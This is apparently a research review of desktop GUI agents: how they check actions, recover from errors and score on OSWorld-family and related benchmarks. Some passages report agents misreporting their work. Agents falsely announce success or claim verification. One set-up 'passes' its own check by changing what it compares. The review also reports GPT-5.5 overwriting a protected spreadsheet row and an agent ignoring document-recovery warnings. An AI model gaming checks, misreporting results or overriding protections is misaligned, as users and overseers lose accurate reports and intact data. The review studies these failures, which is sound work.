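Liu, Zhong and Shi tested the TACTILE layer on macOS tasks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex completed 41.1% of the tasks alone and 50.0% with TACTILE. On tasks where the important controls had useful accessibility data, its completion rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3%, and on the others it rose from 27.8% to 33.3%.

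These percentages fit 62 successes in 151 tasks without the layer and 75 in 150 with it. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.7 points, so the 8.9-point gain is encouraging but could be partly chance. TACTILE also changes how the agent finds and presses its targets, so we can't credit the gain solely to the agent knowing what is focused or selected.

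A second comparison, on 96 tasks with four different agents, is weaker evidence. The score with TACTILE counts a task as done if the agent succeeded in any of three settings, one of which was the baseline without TACTILE. Liu, Zhong and Shi describe this score as an upper bound. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task in one attempt has an 87.5% chance of completing it at least once in three independent attempts, even if TACTILE doesn't help. The reported gains of 2 to 11 points could therefore come largely from the extra attempts.

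Takeshita and colleagues test more directly whether it helps to tell an agent that its screen is blocked. Their program compares the accessibility list with the one from the previous step. If new elements have appeared on an otherwise unchanged screen, it treats them as a dialog in front of the page. It also looks for words that suggest a dialog, such as "cookie". It then removes duplicates and irrelevant elements and sorts the rest into regions. The team ran Qwen3-VL-32B on 358 OSWorld tasks and counted a task as a success if either of two attempts worked.

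| What the agent received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | 7.0% |
| Flat accessibility list | 15.6% |
| List with only dialog detection added | 13.4% |
| List with dialog detection, clean-up and regions | 20.7% |

The full program completed 18 more tasks than the flat list, but dialog detection alone completed eight fewer. Separating the dialog clearly mattered on the flight-booking page, so blocking dialogs may be too rare in OSWorld for detection to help on its own. The detection rules could also make mistakes, such as treating a list of search suggestions as a dialog. The full program's 5.1-point gain is evidence that a shorter, better organised description of the screen helps, but only weak evidence that information about modes does.

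Accessibility data has limits that better agent software cannot fix. Applications may leave controls unnamed, report out-of-date states, or list actions that don't work reliably. Large windows produce too much data. For example, the date picker in Zoom's scheduling window brought the count to 468 elements. TACTILE has to drop most of them, and it may drop one that the agent needs later. Video timelines, remote desktops and drawing canvases expose little or nothing. Blender draws its own interface, so an agent would probably still have to read the words "Edit Mode" from the screenshot. The standard properties also describe individual controls, so a mode that belongs to the whole application appears in the data only if some control displays it.

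Access to the current state also doesn't help an agent that needs an earlier one. Every model in the blind-user study received both the accessibility tree and the screenshot, but the models still lost track of earlier context. The agent that lost the sheet could have avoided the error by noting the active sheet's name before creating the new one.

### Actions that work from any mode

An agent can also choose actions that don't depend on knowing the current mode. In Blender, Tab switches between Object Mode and Edit Mode, so an agent that presses it while mistaken about the current mode ends up in the wrong one. Choosing "Edit Mode" by name from the menu in the header takes an extra click or two, but it ends in Edit Mode from either starting point.

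The vi experts in the Toronto experiments used the same trick, often pressing Escape an extra time to make sure they were in navigation mode. This normally causes nothing more than a beep. They couldn't do the same with the pedal that switched modes at each press, because an extra press would have put them in the wrong mode. But an agent can safely press Escape only when there is nothing to cancel. In Blender, for example, Escape discards an unconfirmed bevel.

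Using menus instead of shortcuts can help an agent notice that it is in the wrong mode. In Blender, the bevel command is in the Edge menu, which is only available in Edit Mode, so an agent in Object Mode won't find the menu. Blender's manual says that a missing option may mean the user is in the wrong mode. If the agent presses Ctrl+B in Object Mode instead, Blender performs a different operation without warning.

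Keyboard shortcuts make skill libraries such as CUA-Skill fast and let agents act without pointing, but the keys can do the wrong thing if the application is in the wrong mode. A skill can prevent this by setting the mode before it sends any keys, provided its author knew which mode the keys needed.

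## Checking what an action did and knowing when to stop

A skill that sets the mode first can still send a key that the program ignores. A click can land just beside a switch, a shortcut can arrive before a dialog has finished opening, and a typed number can stay in its field without changing the file. Programs rarely report these failures, so an agent notices them only if it compares the screen before and after the action.

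An agent that skips the comparison can rely only on its record of the actions it chose, which doesn't show what those actions did. If a click misses while the agent is trying to switch on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode, the record still lists the click.

| Step | What the agent's record shows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened Settings | Settings opened |
| 2 | Opened the Notifications page | The page opened |
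| 3 | Clicked the Do Not Disturb switch | The click landed beside the switch |
| 4 | Finished, mode is on | The mode is still off |

Every step makes sense given the record, so the agent stops at the right panel with nothing changed. Errors like this tend to go unnoticed at the end of a run. If the Notifications page had failed to open, the agent would have found no switch to click and would probably have noticed. Only the closing action follows the click on the switch, so no later step would expose a failed click. A change in the switch is also easier to miss, because the switch takes up a tiny part of the screen, while opening a page redraws most of it.

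*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a run on this task. The agent reported clicking the switch at step 4 and announced success at step 5, but the task had failed. A second agent, assigned to judge the run, found no decisive evidence in the screenshots and had to open the interface and run several shell commands to confirm the failure. *GUI vs. CLI* lists this lack of self-checking as one of three recurring errors of agents that work through the screen.

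### Two reasons for stopping early

An agent may stop early because it believes a required change has happened, or because it doesn't know the change is required. The agent that selected PDF but never clicked Save could have made either mistake, and the final screen would look the same. Comparing screens helps with the first mistake, since the expected change is missing. It does little for an agent that doesn't know about the Save step, because everything it did had the effect it expected. That agent needs a better list of the task's steps, which a manual or a skill can supply.

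An experiment on browser agents partly separates the two. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks twice, once on a normal website and once on an altered version, with the same instruction and success test. Six agents that read the page as text failed 39.6% to 68.0% of the tasks they had solved on the normal site, even though they evidently knew the necessary steps.

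A forged confirmation, in which the server appeared to accept a change but saved nothing, caused more failures than any other alteration. The six agents failed 70% of these runs, but the forgery explains only part of that figure because they also failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites. An agent could have caught every forgery by reading the saved data again.

Across all the alterations, Yin and colleagues classed 75% of the six agents' failures as belief failures, meaning that the agent itself ended the run with part of the required work undone. The label covers both reasons for stopping, because the agent need not have claimed success and some alterations added a hidden prerequisite. The alterations also make false beliefs more likely than they would be on ordinary websites. On the altered sites, people's pass rate on a first attempt fell by 10.0 points, compared with an average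 of 22.9 points for the agents.

By contrast, when agents saw only screenshots, most of their failures (57%) ended without any closing action, often after the agent had repeated the same step. These agents passed only 5.6% to 15.8% of the altered tasks, and many probably got stuck before they could have stopped early.

On ordinary desktops the problem is smaller but still common. In the blind-user study *Are We There Yet?*, GPT-5 failed to recognise when to stop in 76 of its 431 partly completed attempts, or 17.6%. That count includes agents that carried on too long, such as one that created the new Excel sheet the user wanted, did not notice it had finished, and kept adding sheets.

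Telling an agent to verify its work before it stops is not enough. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs of an agent on command-line tasks. In 35 of them, the agent ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. The agent never sees the grader's test, so it has to invent its own. On one task, two set-ups each reduced their count of mismatches to zero, but one did so by repairing the work and the other by changing what it compared. An agent checking its own work on screen faces the same difficulty, though these were not GUI tasks.

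### Can models tell what an action did?

To check an action, a model has to understand how one screen leads to the next. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, July 2026) tests this directly, using recordings of people doing office work on Ubuntu. The model answers questions about screenshots and does not operate a computer.

In the first task, the model is given three shuffled screenshots from one recording and has to put them in chronological order. In 105 of the 463 items, one of the three screenshots is a decoy from a different recording, which the model has to reject. The decoys imitate a stale window or the wrong version of a file getting into an agent's history. The model isn't told which items contain a decoy, and random guessing would get 8.3% right.

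The second task has 1,550 pairs of screenshots, taken one second before and one second after a single action. The model must identify the action as a click, drag, scroll, typed text or key command, and give its details, such as the point clicked or the keys pressed.

Gemini 3.6 Flash was the best of the eight models at putting screenshots in order. It got 65.1% of the items without a decoy exactly right, and 65.7% of those with one. On the items with a decoy, Claude Opus 4.8 spotted it 97.1% of the time but got the whole answer right only 51.4% of the time. Only two screenshots remain once the decoy is removed, and guessing their order would have given it nearly 49%, so it did little better than chance at telling which came first.

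Two of the weaker models, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, made 38% to 46% of their errors by copying the order in which the screenshots appeared, compared with about one in six expected by chance. Giving models the task instruction improved their rejection of decoys by 6.9 points on average but lowered their ordering score by 2.2 points. More reasoning made little difference.

The results for the second task, below, are F1 scores, which combine how often a model is right when it names a type of action with the share of actions of that type that it finds. A perfect score is 1. Clicks make up 71% of the pairs, so the overall score gives the five types equal weight. A model that always answered "click" would score 0.17 overall.

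| Model | All types (F1) | Click (F1) | Drag (F1) | Key command (F1) | Exact keys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 38.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 15.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 8.0% |
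| Holo 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 2.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 9.8% |

Pillai and colleagues conclude that recognising the type of action is harder for models than locating it, since models usually located a drag well once they had recognised it as one. Models did worst on drags and key commands, which are often involved in an agent's mode errors and value errors.

The test is harder than an agent's own check in one respect, because the model has to infer the action from the screenshots. An agent already has a record of its action and only has to decide whether the screen matches it. That may be why Claude Sonnet 5, with a reported score of 81.2% on OSWorld, put only 39.3% of the screenshot sets in the right order. However, Pillai and colleagues kept the best result when a model needed several tries, which inflates the scores. The strongest models of late 2026 are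 newer than any of the eight tested.

*EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, is a similar test for websites. It has 1,000 items for each of three tasks. The model puts three to five screenshots in order, names the action taken between two consecutive screenshots, including any text typed or option chosen, or picks the true next screen from two candidates.

Raw scores on the three tasks are not comparable, because guessing gets half of the third task right and only 8% of the first. The benchmark's own scale, EvoGain, corrects for this. Each score becomes the share of the distance from random guessing to perfection that the model has covered:

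gain = 100 × (score − random) / (100 − random)

EvoGain is the average of the three gains, so a random guesser scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The best of the 28 model configurations, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 60.4.

| Task | Random guessing | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the screenshots in order | 8.0% | 58.3% | 54.7 |
| Name the action and its value | 15.0% | 65.4% | 59.3 |
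| Pick the next screen | 49.9% | 83.6% | 67.3 |

The runner-up, Seed 2.0 Lite, scored 50.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 43.4. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, scored only 25.4. The main comparison shrank every screenshot to at most 512 pixels on its longer side, too small to read much of the text on a page, so it probably understates what the models can do. Higher resolution helped them name actions but did not consistently help them pick the next screen. Yang and colleagues also ran one model with black images instead of screenshots. Its scores on ordering and on picking the next screen fell to about chance, but it still named the right type of action 43% of the time, compared with 57.5% with screenshots. Part of that score must therefore come from guessing which actions are common.

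Five models with published OSWorld results ranked in nearly the same order on EvoGain. This doesn't show that understanding transitions makes an agent succeed, because the sample is small and stronger models tend to be better at both.

### When the screen evidence is already wrong

A model can compare two screenshots correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if its software gives it the wrong ones. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, looked for such faults in 40 open-source agent applications. They reviewed about 2,000 issue reports, confirmed 99 defects, and then searched the other applications for the same mistakes, which gave them 335 confirmed failures.

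In 88 of the 335 cases (26.3%), the agent worked from screen evidence that was missing, wrong, out of date or incomplete. For example, the desktop version of UI-TARS keeps a small transparent status window on top of the screen. When the agent tried to send a WhatsApp message, it typed the text correctly and clicked at the send button's coordinates, but the click went to its own status window. Clevrr-Computer always gave the model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size.

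Another 18.2% of the failures came from feedback that no longer matched the program's state. In an application called cua, the key-press tool reported success before the operating system had finished redrawing the screen. The next screenshot still showed the old state, so an agent relying on it would conclude that its key press had failed.

The remaining 55.5% arose when the software went ahead with a step that was invalid, premature or making no progress. In one case, taking a screenshot closed the dropdown menu the agent had just opened. The agent reopened it, the next screenshot closed it again, and the loop continued. In 65% of the applications, at least one failure was caused by a missing check for progress.

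These percentages are shares of catalogued software faults, so they do not mean that a quarter of failed tasks come from bad screenshots. A fault that spoils every run counts the same as one that appears once a month. Searching for copies of each mistake also gives extra weight to the kinds that are easy to find in source code. Commercial agents may have fewer of these faults. Still, 119 of the failures produced wrong behaviour with no crash or error message, and a better model would not have fixed the underlying software.

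### Comparing the screens in two stages

Many agents have a component, usually called a reflector, that uses screenshots from before and after each action to judge whether the action worked. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, examined 223 failed OSWorld runs of an agent with a reflector and traced 61 of the failures to it. In 43 of the 61, the reflector misidentified what had changed on the screen. In the other 18, it identified the change correctly but judged it wrongly.

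Missing a change on screen can waste a run. In one case, the agent had to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked next to the 2, and a thin text cursor appeared there. The reflector reported that nothing had changed, so the agent clicked again, and did so four times without making progress.

Ma and colleagues split the reflector's job into two stages. In the first, an ordinary program compares the screenshots pixel by pixel, draws numbered red boxes around the regions that differ, and circles the point of the click. A model then describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant changes, such as the clock updating. At this stage the model receives the click's coordinates but not its purpose, so it is less likely to report a change just because the click was meant to cause it. In the second stage, the model receives the intended action and the remaining evidence and decides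 whether the action worked.

The new reflector improved every model that the team tested, averaged over three runs:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before | After | WindowsAgentArena, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-32B | 37.8% | 44.9% | 29.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.4% | 38.4% | 31.6% | 37.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.4% | 59.7% | 47.4% | 52.9% |
| Seed-1.8 | 44.9% | 49.2% | 48.2% | 51.3% |

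The average gain was 5.94 points on OSWorld-Verified and 4.95 on WindowsAgentArena. Runs varied by about one point at most, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Separating the two stages produced most of the gain. With GUI-Owl-32B, adding boxes to the old reflector raised the score by 0.3 points, while using the two stages without boxes raised it by 4.3. Each task took 13% to 16% longer.

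A better reflector still leaves most failures in place. With GUI-Owl-32B, the reflector's share of correct judgements rose from 80.4% to 87.5%, and the failures traced to it dropped from 61 to 27. Total failed tasks fell by less, from 223 to 199. In LibreOffice Calc, failures traced to the reflector fell from 23 to 11, but total failed tasks rose from 37 to 41. In another task, the agent had to move a table on a slide and dragged the text instead. The new reflector detected the mistake, but the agent never undid it.

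The reflector can also misjudge evidence it has seen. In a task to export a picture as export.jpg, the agent typed the name without clearing the field, which produced export.jpg.jpg. The reflector noticed the doubled extension but attributed it to normal system behaviour and accepted the result.

### Training agents to recover from their own errors

An agent that notices a mistake still has to repair it. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*. They built 1,216 test cases from failed runs of 12 agents. Experts found the step that caused each failure, and the researchers rebuilt the state of the computer at that point or a few steps later. A new agent then had to finish the task from there, with the mistaken steps in its history.

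| Model | Noticed the error | Finished, taking over 1 step after it | Finished, taking over 5 steps after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B pointing | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| RoTS-32B (their own model) | 58.8% | 41.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |

Every agent did worse the later it took over. GPT-5.1 noticed errors about equally often with and without a separate pointing model, but it finished nearly three times as many tasks with the pointing model, so noticing errors was not the whole problem.

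Recovery rates also varied with the kind of mistake. Agents recovered in 42.6% of cases where an action had changed nothing, presumably because the program was still in a good state. They recovered in 28.6% of cases where an earlier agent had skipped a necessary step, such as clicking Save, and in 12.7% where it had worked on the wrong file, cells or slide. The rate was lowest, at 11.1%, where an agent hadn't realised that the task was already done or was impossible, though only 13 of the original runs were of that type.

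Bu and colleagues argue that agents recover badly from errors because the mistakes in their training data differ from the ones they make themselves. People who record demonstrations make slips that show up at once, while agents make planning errors that may surface several steps later. The team let three existing agents attempt 20,000 tasks and built a tree of attempts for each one. In successful attempts, they returned to points where the agent often chose badly and let it try again to uncover new mistakes. In failed attempts, they located the error, went back to that state, and had an agent continue from there with written advice on how to recover. They kept only the steps that a separate critic model judged correct, about 800,000 in all.

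The 32-billion-parameter model trained on this data completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks, against 34.1% for OpenCUA-32B, a model of the same size trained largely on human demonstrations. It was also more consistent, completing 33.8% of the tasks in all four of its runs, compared with 15.5% for OpenCUA.

The smaller controlled comparisons show more clearly what recovery examples add, because they hold the amount of data at 100,000 steps. A model trained on human demonstrations without any recovery steps completed 15.3% of OSWorld. Replacing a tenth of the data with human recoveries raised this to 16.1%, and using agents' recoveries instead raised it to 18.8%. A model trained entirely on the agents' data reached 21.4%. But when recovery steps made up 30% of the data, the score fell to 14.8%, lower than with none. Even the final model sometimes second-guessed itself until it ran out of steps.

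### Scoring execution apart from purpose

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a whole run according to its outcome, so every action in a failed run gets the same low reward, including the accurate clicks that opened the right panel before another click missed the switch. Rewarding individual steps can fix this, but a judge has to know what each step was for, and that may become clear only later.

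Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, have a model divide a finished run into groups of actions that share a subgoal, such as "open the notification settings". A critic then gives each action two labels. One says whether the agent carried it out (completed, partial, failed or uncertain). The other says what it contributed to the subgoal, on a six-point list from "milestone" to "harmful". A click that lands perfectly on the wrong menu would get a good first label and a poor second one. A fixed table turns the two labels into a score between 0 and 1, and the critic scores each group in the same way for its contribution to the whole task. The reward for an action is then

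reward = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

An action with a perfect score earns 1 if its group helped the task fully and 0.1 if its group contributed nothing, while an action that scores 0 earns 0 in any group.

Shang and colleagues used these rewards to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B on tasks in Chrome and two LibreOffice programs. Averaged over three evaluations, the original model completed 22.6% of 140 OSWorld tasks. Training on outcomes alone raised this to 30.4%, and adding the step rewards raised it to 34.5%. The last gain of 4.1 points is encouraging but far from certain, because it is smaller than the standard deviation between evaluations, which was 5.7, and 75 of the 140 tasks were also training tasks.

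The critic makes many mistakes. On a set of important good and bad actions, it agreed with human labels 81.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for GPT-5 with the best standard prompt. On a second benchmark with labels for every step, it found 57.0% of the wrong steps, and only 30.9% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Missed or wrongly flagged steps probably do less harm in training, where they average out over many runs, than in an agent that acts on each judgment.

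### Correct actions that change nothing visible

All of these methods start from what the screen shows, but some correct actions change it little or not at all. Clicking a colour before drawing may change nothing until the drawing starts, and saving a file may only remove a single character from the title bar. When Pillai and colleagues reviewed their recorded actions, they kept only 1,550 of 2,732 screenshot pairs because the rest didn't clearly point to a single action.

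An unchanged screen is therefore ambiguous. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions fail and leave the screen unchanged, and 5% of its successful actions also leave it unchanged. (These numbers are only an illustration.) When the agent sees no change, the probability that the action failed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 51%

Always retrying would be a mistake about half the time, and a second click on a switch turns it off again. To handle this, Ma and colleagues state in the reflector's prompt that a correct click may occasionally have no visible effect and that the agent can then assume success. This is reasonable for a colour palette, but if the model applied it to the missed Do Not Disturb click, it would count that click as successful. They also instruct the reflector to accept a value very close to the target, although a user who asked for 20 would want exactly 20.

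Another approach is to look beyond the current screen. In *Screenshots Are Not State*, Abrich (2026) argues that a single screenshot can't confirm a change it doesn't show, such as one in another tab or a closed folder. His system leaves ordinary navigation unchecked and focuses on the few actions that commit something, such as submitting a form. After such an action, it checks the new screen for error messages and the saved values. If that isn't enough, it reopens the record or reads it in a separate session.

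Checking fewer actions also reduces false alarms. If a check wrongly rejects a good action with probability ε, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72% over 25 steps but 10% over two commits. Abrich assumes that a false alarm ends the run. In Ma and colleagues' agent, it prompts another attempt, and the agent completed many tasks even though its reflector was wrong in about one judgement in eight.

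When the main agent tries to finish, *StateAct* (2026) starts a separate checker that receives only the user's instruction and access to the machine, so the agent's history and reasons for finishing can't influence it. The checker must find the file or database named in the task and inspect the saved contents. If something is missing, it sends the agent back, up to three times.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a rule that requires evidence before an agent may finish, using simulated tools rather than real applications. Agents started with work that was incomplete but still recoverable. They stopped without supporting evidence in 40 of 66 runs under an ordinary controller, and never did so under the rule. The paper also reports that the improvement has a drawback.

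Abrich's results show how large that drawback can be. On 52 runs of administrative health-care tasks, his system cut the share in which the agent wrongly reported success from 61.5% to 1.9%, but it did so by handing 45 runs to a person, and 17 of those had gone right. The share of tasks that the agent completed correctly without help fell from 38.5% to 11.5%. The results were much better on 16 business-software tasks, where false reports of success fell from 31.3% to zero and correct unaided completions rose from 68.8% to 81.3%, though with so small a sample the differences could be due to chance.

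## How small failures add up over long tasks

A checker's false alarms pile up over a long run, and so do the agent's own mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. Its chance of completing a task of n steps is then

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 74% of six-step tasks, such as the brightness edit in GIMP, but only 36% of 20-step tasks.

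Agents also repair some of their errors. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of them, each step leaves lasting damage with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

Repairing half the errors cuts the damage rate from 5% to 2.5% and raises success on 20-step tasks to 60%.

| Steps in the task | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
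|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 318 | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 3,100 | 20% |

The last row uses the average number of steps that Claude Opus 4.7 took per task on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks. At that length, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right has to repair 90% of its errors to complete just 20% of its tasks.

### Errors that cause more errors

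The formula assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next, but real errors aren't independent. For example, an agent that forgets to press Tab in Blender stays in Object Mode, and every editing step after that will probably go wrong until it notices.

Errors of this kind come in clusters, so the share of wrong steps doesn't determine the success rate. If 5% of steps go wrong across 100 attempts at a 20-step task, there are 100 wrong steps. If the errors are independent, they affect about 64 attempts and the other 36 succeed. If instead each bad attempt contains one mistake that spoils ten steps, the same 100 wrong steps come from only ten attempts, and the other 90 succeed.

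Errors that cluster are also harder to repair. In Bu and colleagues' recovery tests, agents did worse the later they took over after a mistake, and even the best finished fewer than half the tasks. Assuming that those agents could repair half of all errors would be optimistic, especially for mistakes discovered late.

### OSWorld and its repaired version

OSWorld's tasks are short, taking a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. The research group XLANG Lab released the benchmark in April 2024 and announced a repaired version in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Agents don't cause every failure on the benchmark. Eight of the 369 tasks depend on Google Drive and may fail to load when a network address changes, so Xie and colleagues let teams leave them out and run the other 361.

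Claude Fable 5 completed 85.0% of OSWorld-Verified in June 2026, according to a table of developers' results in R&D World (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% and GPT-5.5 78.7%. Future Humanism (2026) gives the human score as 72.4%, but that figure comes from the original 2024 tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with scores on the repaired ones.

### OSWorld 2.0

Yuan and colleagues (2026) built *OSWorld 2.0*, a harder test, because they thought the high scores on the first version overstated what agents can do. It has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit a travel expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, matches receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, finds the employee's details in an earlier report, and responds to an email that arrives partway through and changes the claim. Another AI model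 plays the user, and the agent should ask it about any inconsistent evidence.

Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of these tasks when it took one action per step, a bigger drop than length alone explains. By the formula, a success rate of 83.4% on 30-step tasks implies that about 0.6% of steps do lasting damage. At that rate, Opus 4.8 would have completed 32% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which took it 190 steps on average. This estimate is rough because runs vary widely in length, but it suggests that in long workflows, individual steps are also harder or agents repair fewer of their errors.

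OSWorld 2.0 reports two scores. Its tasks have an average of 27 weighted checkpoints, which graders compare with the final state of the computer. The partial score is the average credit an agent earns from these checkpoints. The all-or-nothing score, which Epoch AI uses in its charts, counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes. A claim with one wrong account code might earn most of the partial credit, but a finance office would probably send it back.

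GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score on only the tasks that work without internet access, and OpenAI published no all-or-nothing score for it. Claude Opus 5 has the best all-or-nothing score, 44.3%, on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark. Opus 5's partial-credit score there is 77.7%, so the tasks it failed to finish still earned about 60% of their credit on average.

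### Different scores for the same model

The scores below come from different versions of the test.

| Model | Tasks and settings | Partial | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June tasks, several actions per step | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Leaderboard, highest entry | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Leaderboard, another entry with the same listed settings | 68.3% | 31.4% |
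| Claude Opus 5 | August tasks with extra fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August tasks, offline subset | 70.2% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August tasks with extra fixes | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August tasks, offline subset | 72.6% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | August tasks, offline subset | 69.2% | Not given |

Opus 5's two leaderboard entries differ by 13 points on the all-or-nothing score, although both list maximum reasoning effort and the same tool setting. The leaderboard doesn't explain the difference. Changing the model can make a smaller difference than this. When Anthropic ran its own models under identical conditions, Claude Fable 5 scored 36.1% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 41.7%.

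The "extra fixes" in the table are corrections to task set-up and grading that Anthropic made to the August tasks and reported to the benchmark's developers. Anthropic warns that its results aren't directly comparable with those on earlier releases. They probably also understate the abilities of both Fable models, which scored zero on any task where their safeguards intervened. OpenAI's figures come from a simulation that estimates how long each task takes, about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, says the main trap in reading these scores is mixing releases.

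GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points on the offline subset, which is the fairest comparison in the table. Even there, different teams ran the two models.

Snorkel AI's leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0 does not list GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Snorkel AI does list both for version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, where they passed 47.5% and 46.9% of the tasks. Those scores are weak evidence of how well the models operate software on screen, because graphical software is listed as the main tool for only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks, according to Yuan and colleagues.

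### What goes wrong in a long workflow

Yuan and colleagues inspected runs by models up to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and concluded that agents seldom fail because they can't click or write code. More often, they lose track of the task, including which requirements still apply, which items they have dealt with, and what they found 200 steps earlier.

In a purchasing task, for example, the agent has to enter approved purchases in a spreadsheet while new chat messages change the budget and the list of vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. On the expense claim, Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence, but the daily allowance and attachments no longer matched the requirements by the time it submitted the claim. This is similar to the short task in which an agent inserted a page number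 but forgot to centre it, except that in the claim, hundreds of steps separated reading the requirement from acting on it.

Some failures come from the delay between the screenshot and the click. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the page, so its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Locating the button more accurately in a still image wouldn't help, because the coordinates were right when the harness took the screenshot. A person can close the advertisement easily. This may be one reason that only 11.1% of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour were easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard.

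Agents also still struggle to set exact values. When agents rebuilt a support bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a program for designing parts, the result looked right but had the wrong geometry. Yuan and colleagues put most weight on lost task state, but judging by their scores, precision seems about as serious a problem for Opus 4.7. Its partial score was 43.9% on tasks that need visual and spatial precision, and at least 45.1% on tasks whose requirements change midway. Tasks can belong to more than one group, so neither score isolates a cause.

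The agents also spent little time finding and fixing mistakes. Yuan and colleagues divided the runs into five-step stretches and labelled each by the agent's main activity. Checking results was the main activity in 9.8% of the stretches, and recovery and repair together in less than 7%. Because the agents failed at least four tasks in five, many errors must have gone unnoticed or uncorrected. After meeting an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice, one agent repeatedly shut the program down and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

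The study has no count of runs for each kind of failure, and most of its comparisons of behaviour rest on one run per model. Its results also cover more than the graphical interface. Code, file operations and direct calls to programs made up 78% of GPT-5.5's actions, which let it avoid many of the controls a person would use. The newer models in the table finish about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.8, and their mix of failures may differ.

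### OSWorld-Pro and the steps inside a run

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) measures agents' progress during tasks. Its benchmark has 305 tasks, each with an average of 9.2 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. For example, a task might require the agent to open a video, save a frame and place it in a document. The tasks use 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on less common versions of Linux.

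Human annotators labelled every step of a set of recorded runs with the subgoal it was for, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Wang and colleagues then tested AI judges against these labels and used the best one, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score other models. It agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a second human. A task counts as a success if the agent completes every subgoal that is possible at some point in the run, so an agent that later undoes one may still pass.

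Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 75.7% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks. Wang and colleagues compare this with 83.4% on the older OSWorld, but the two figures probably belong to different models. They elsewhere attribute the 83.4% to "the top Opus model", and R&D World lists the same score for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 77.7% on OSWorld-Pro, 5.7 points lower than on OSWorld. With 305 tasks, the standard error is about 2.4 points, too large to separate Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 74.8%. The open model MiniMax M3 fell much further, from 75.2% to 28.9%, and completed 4.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0.

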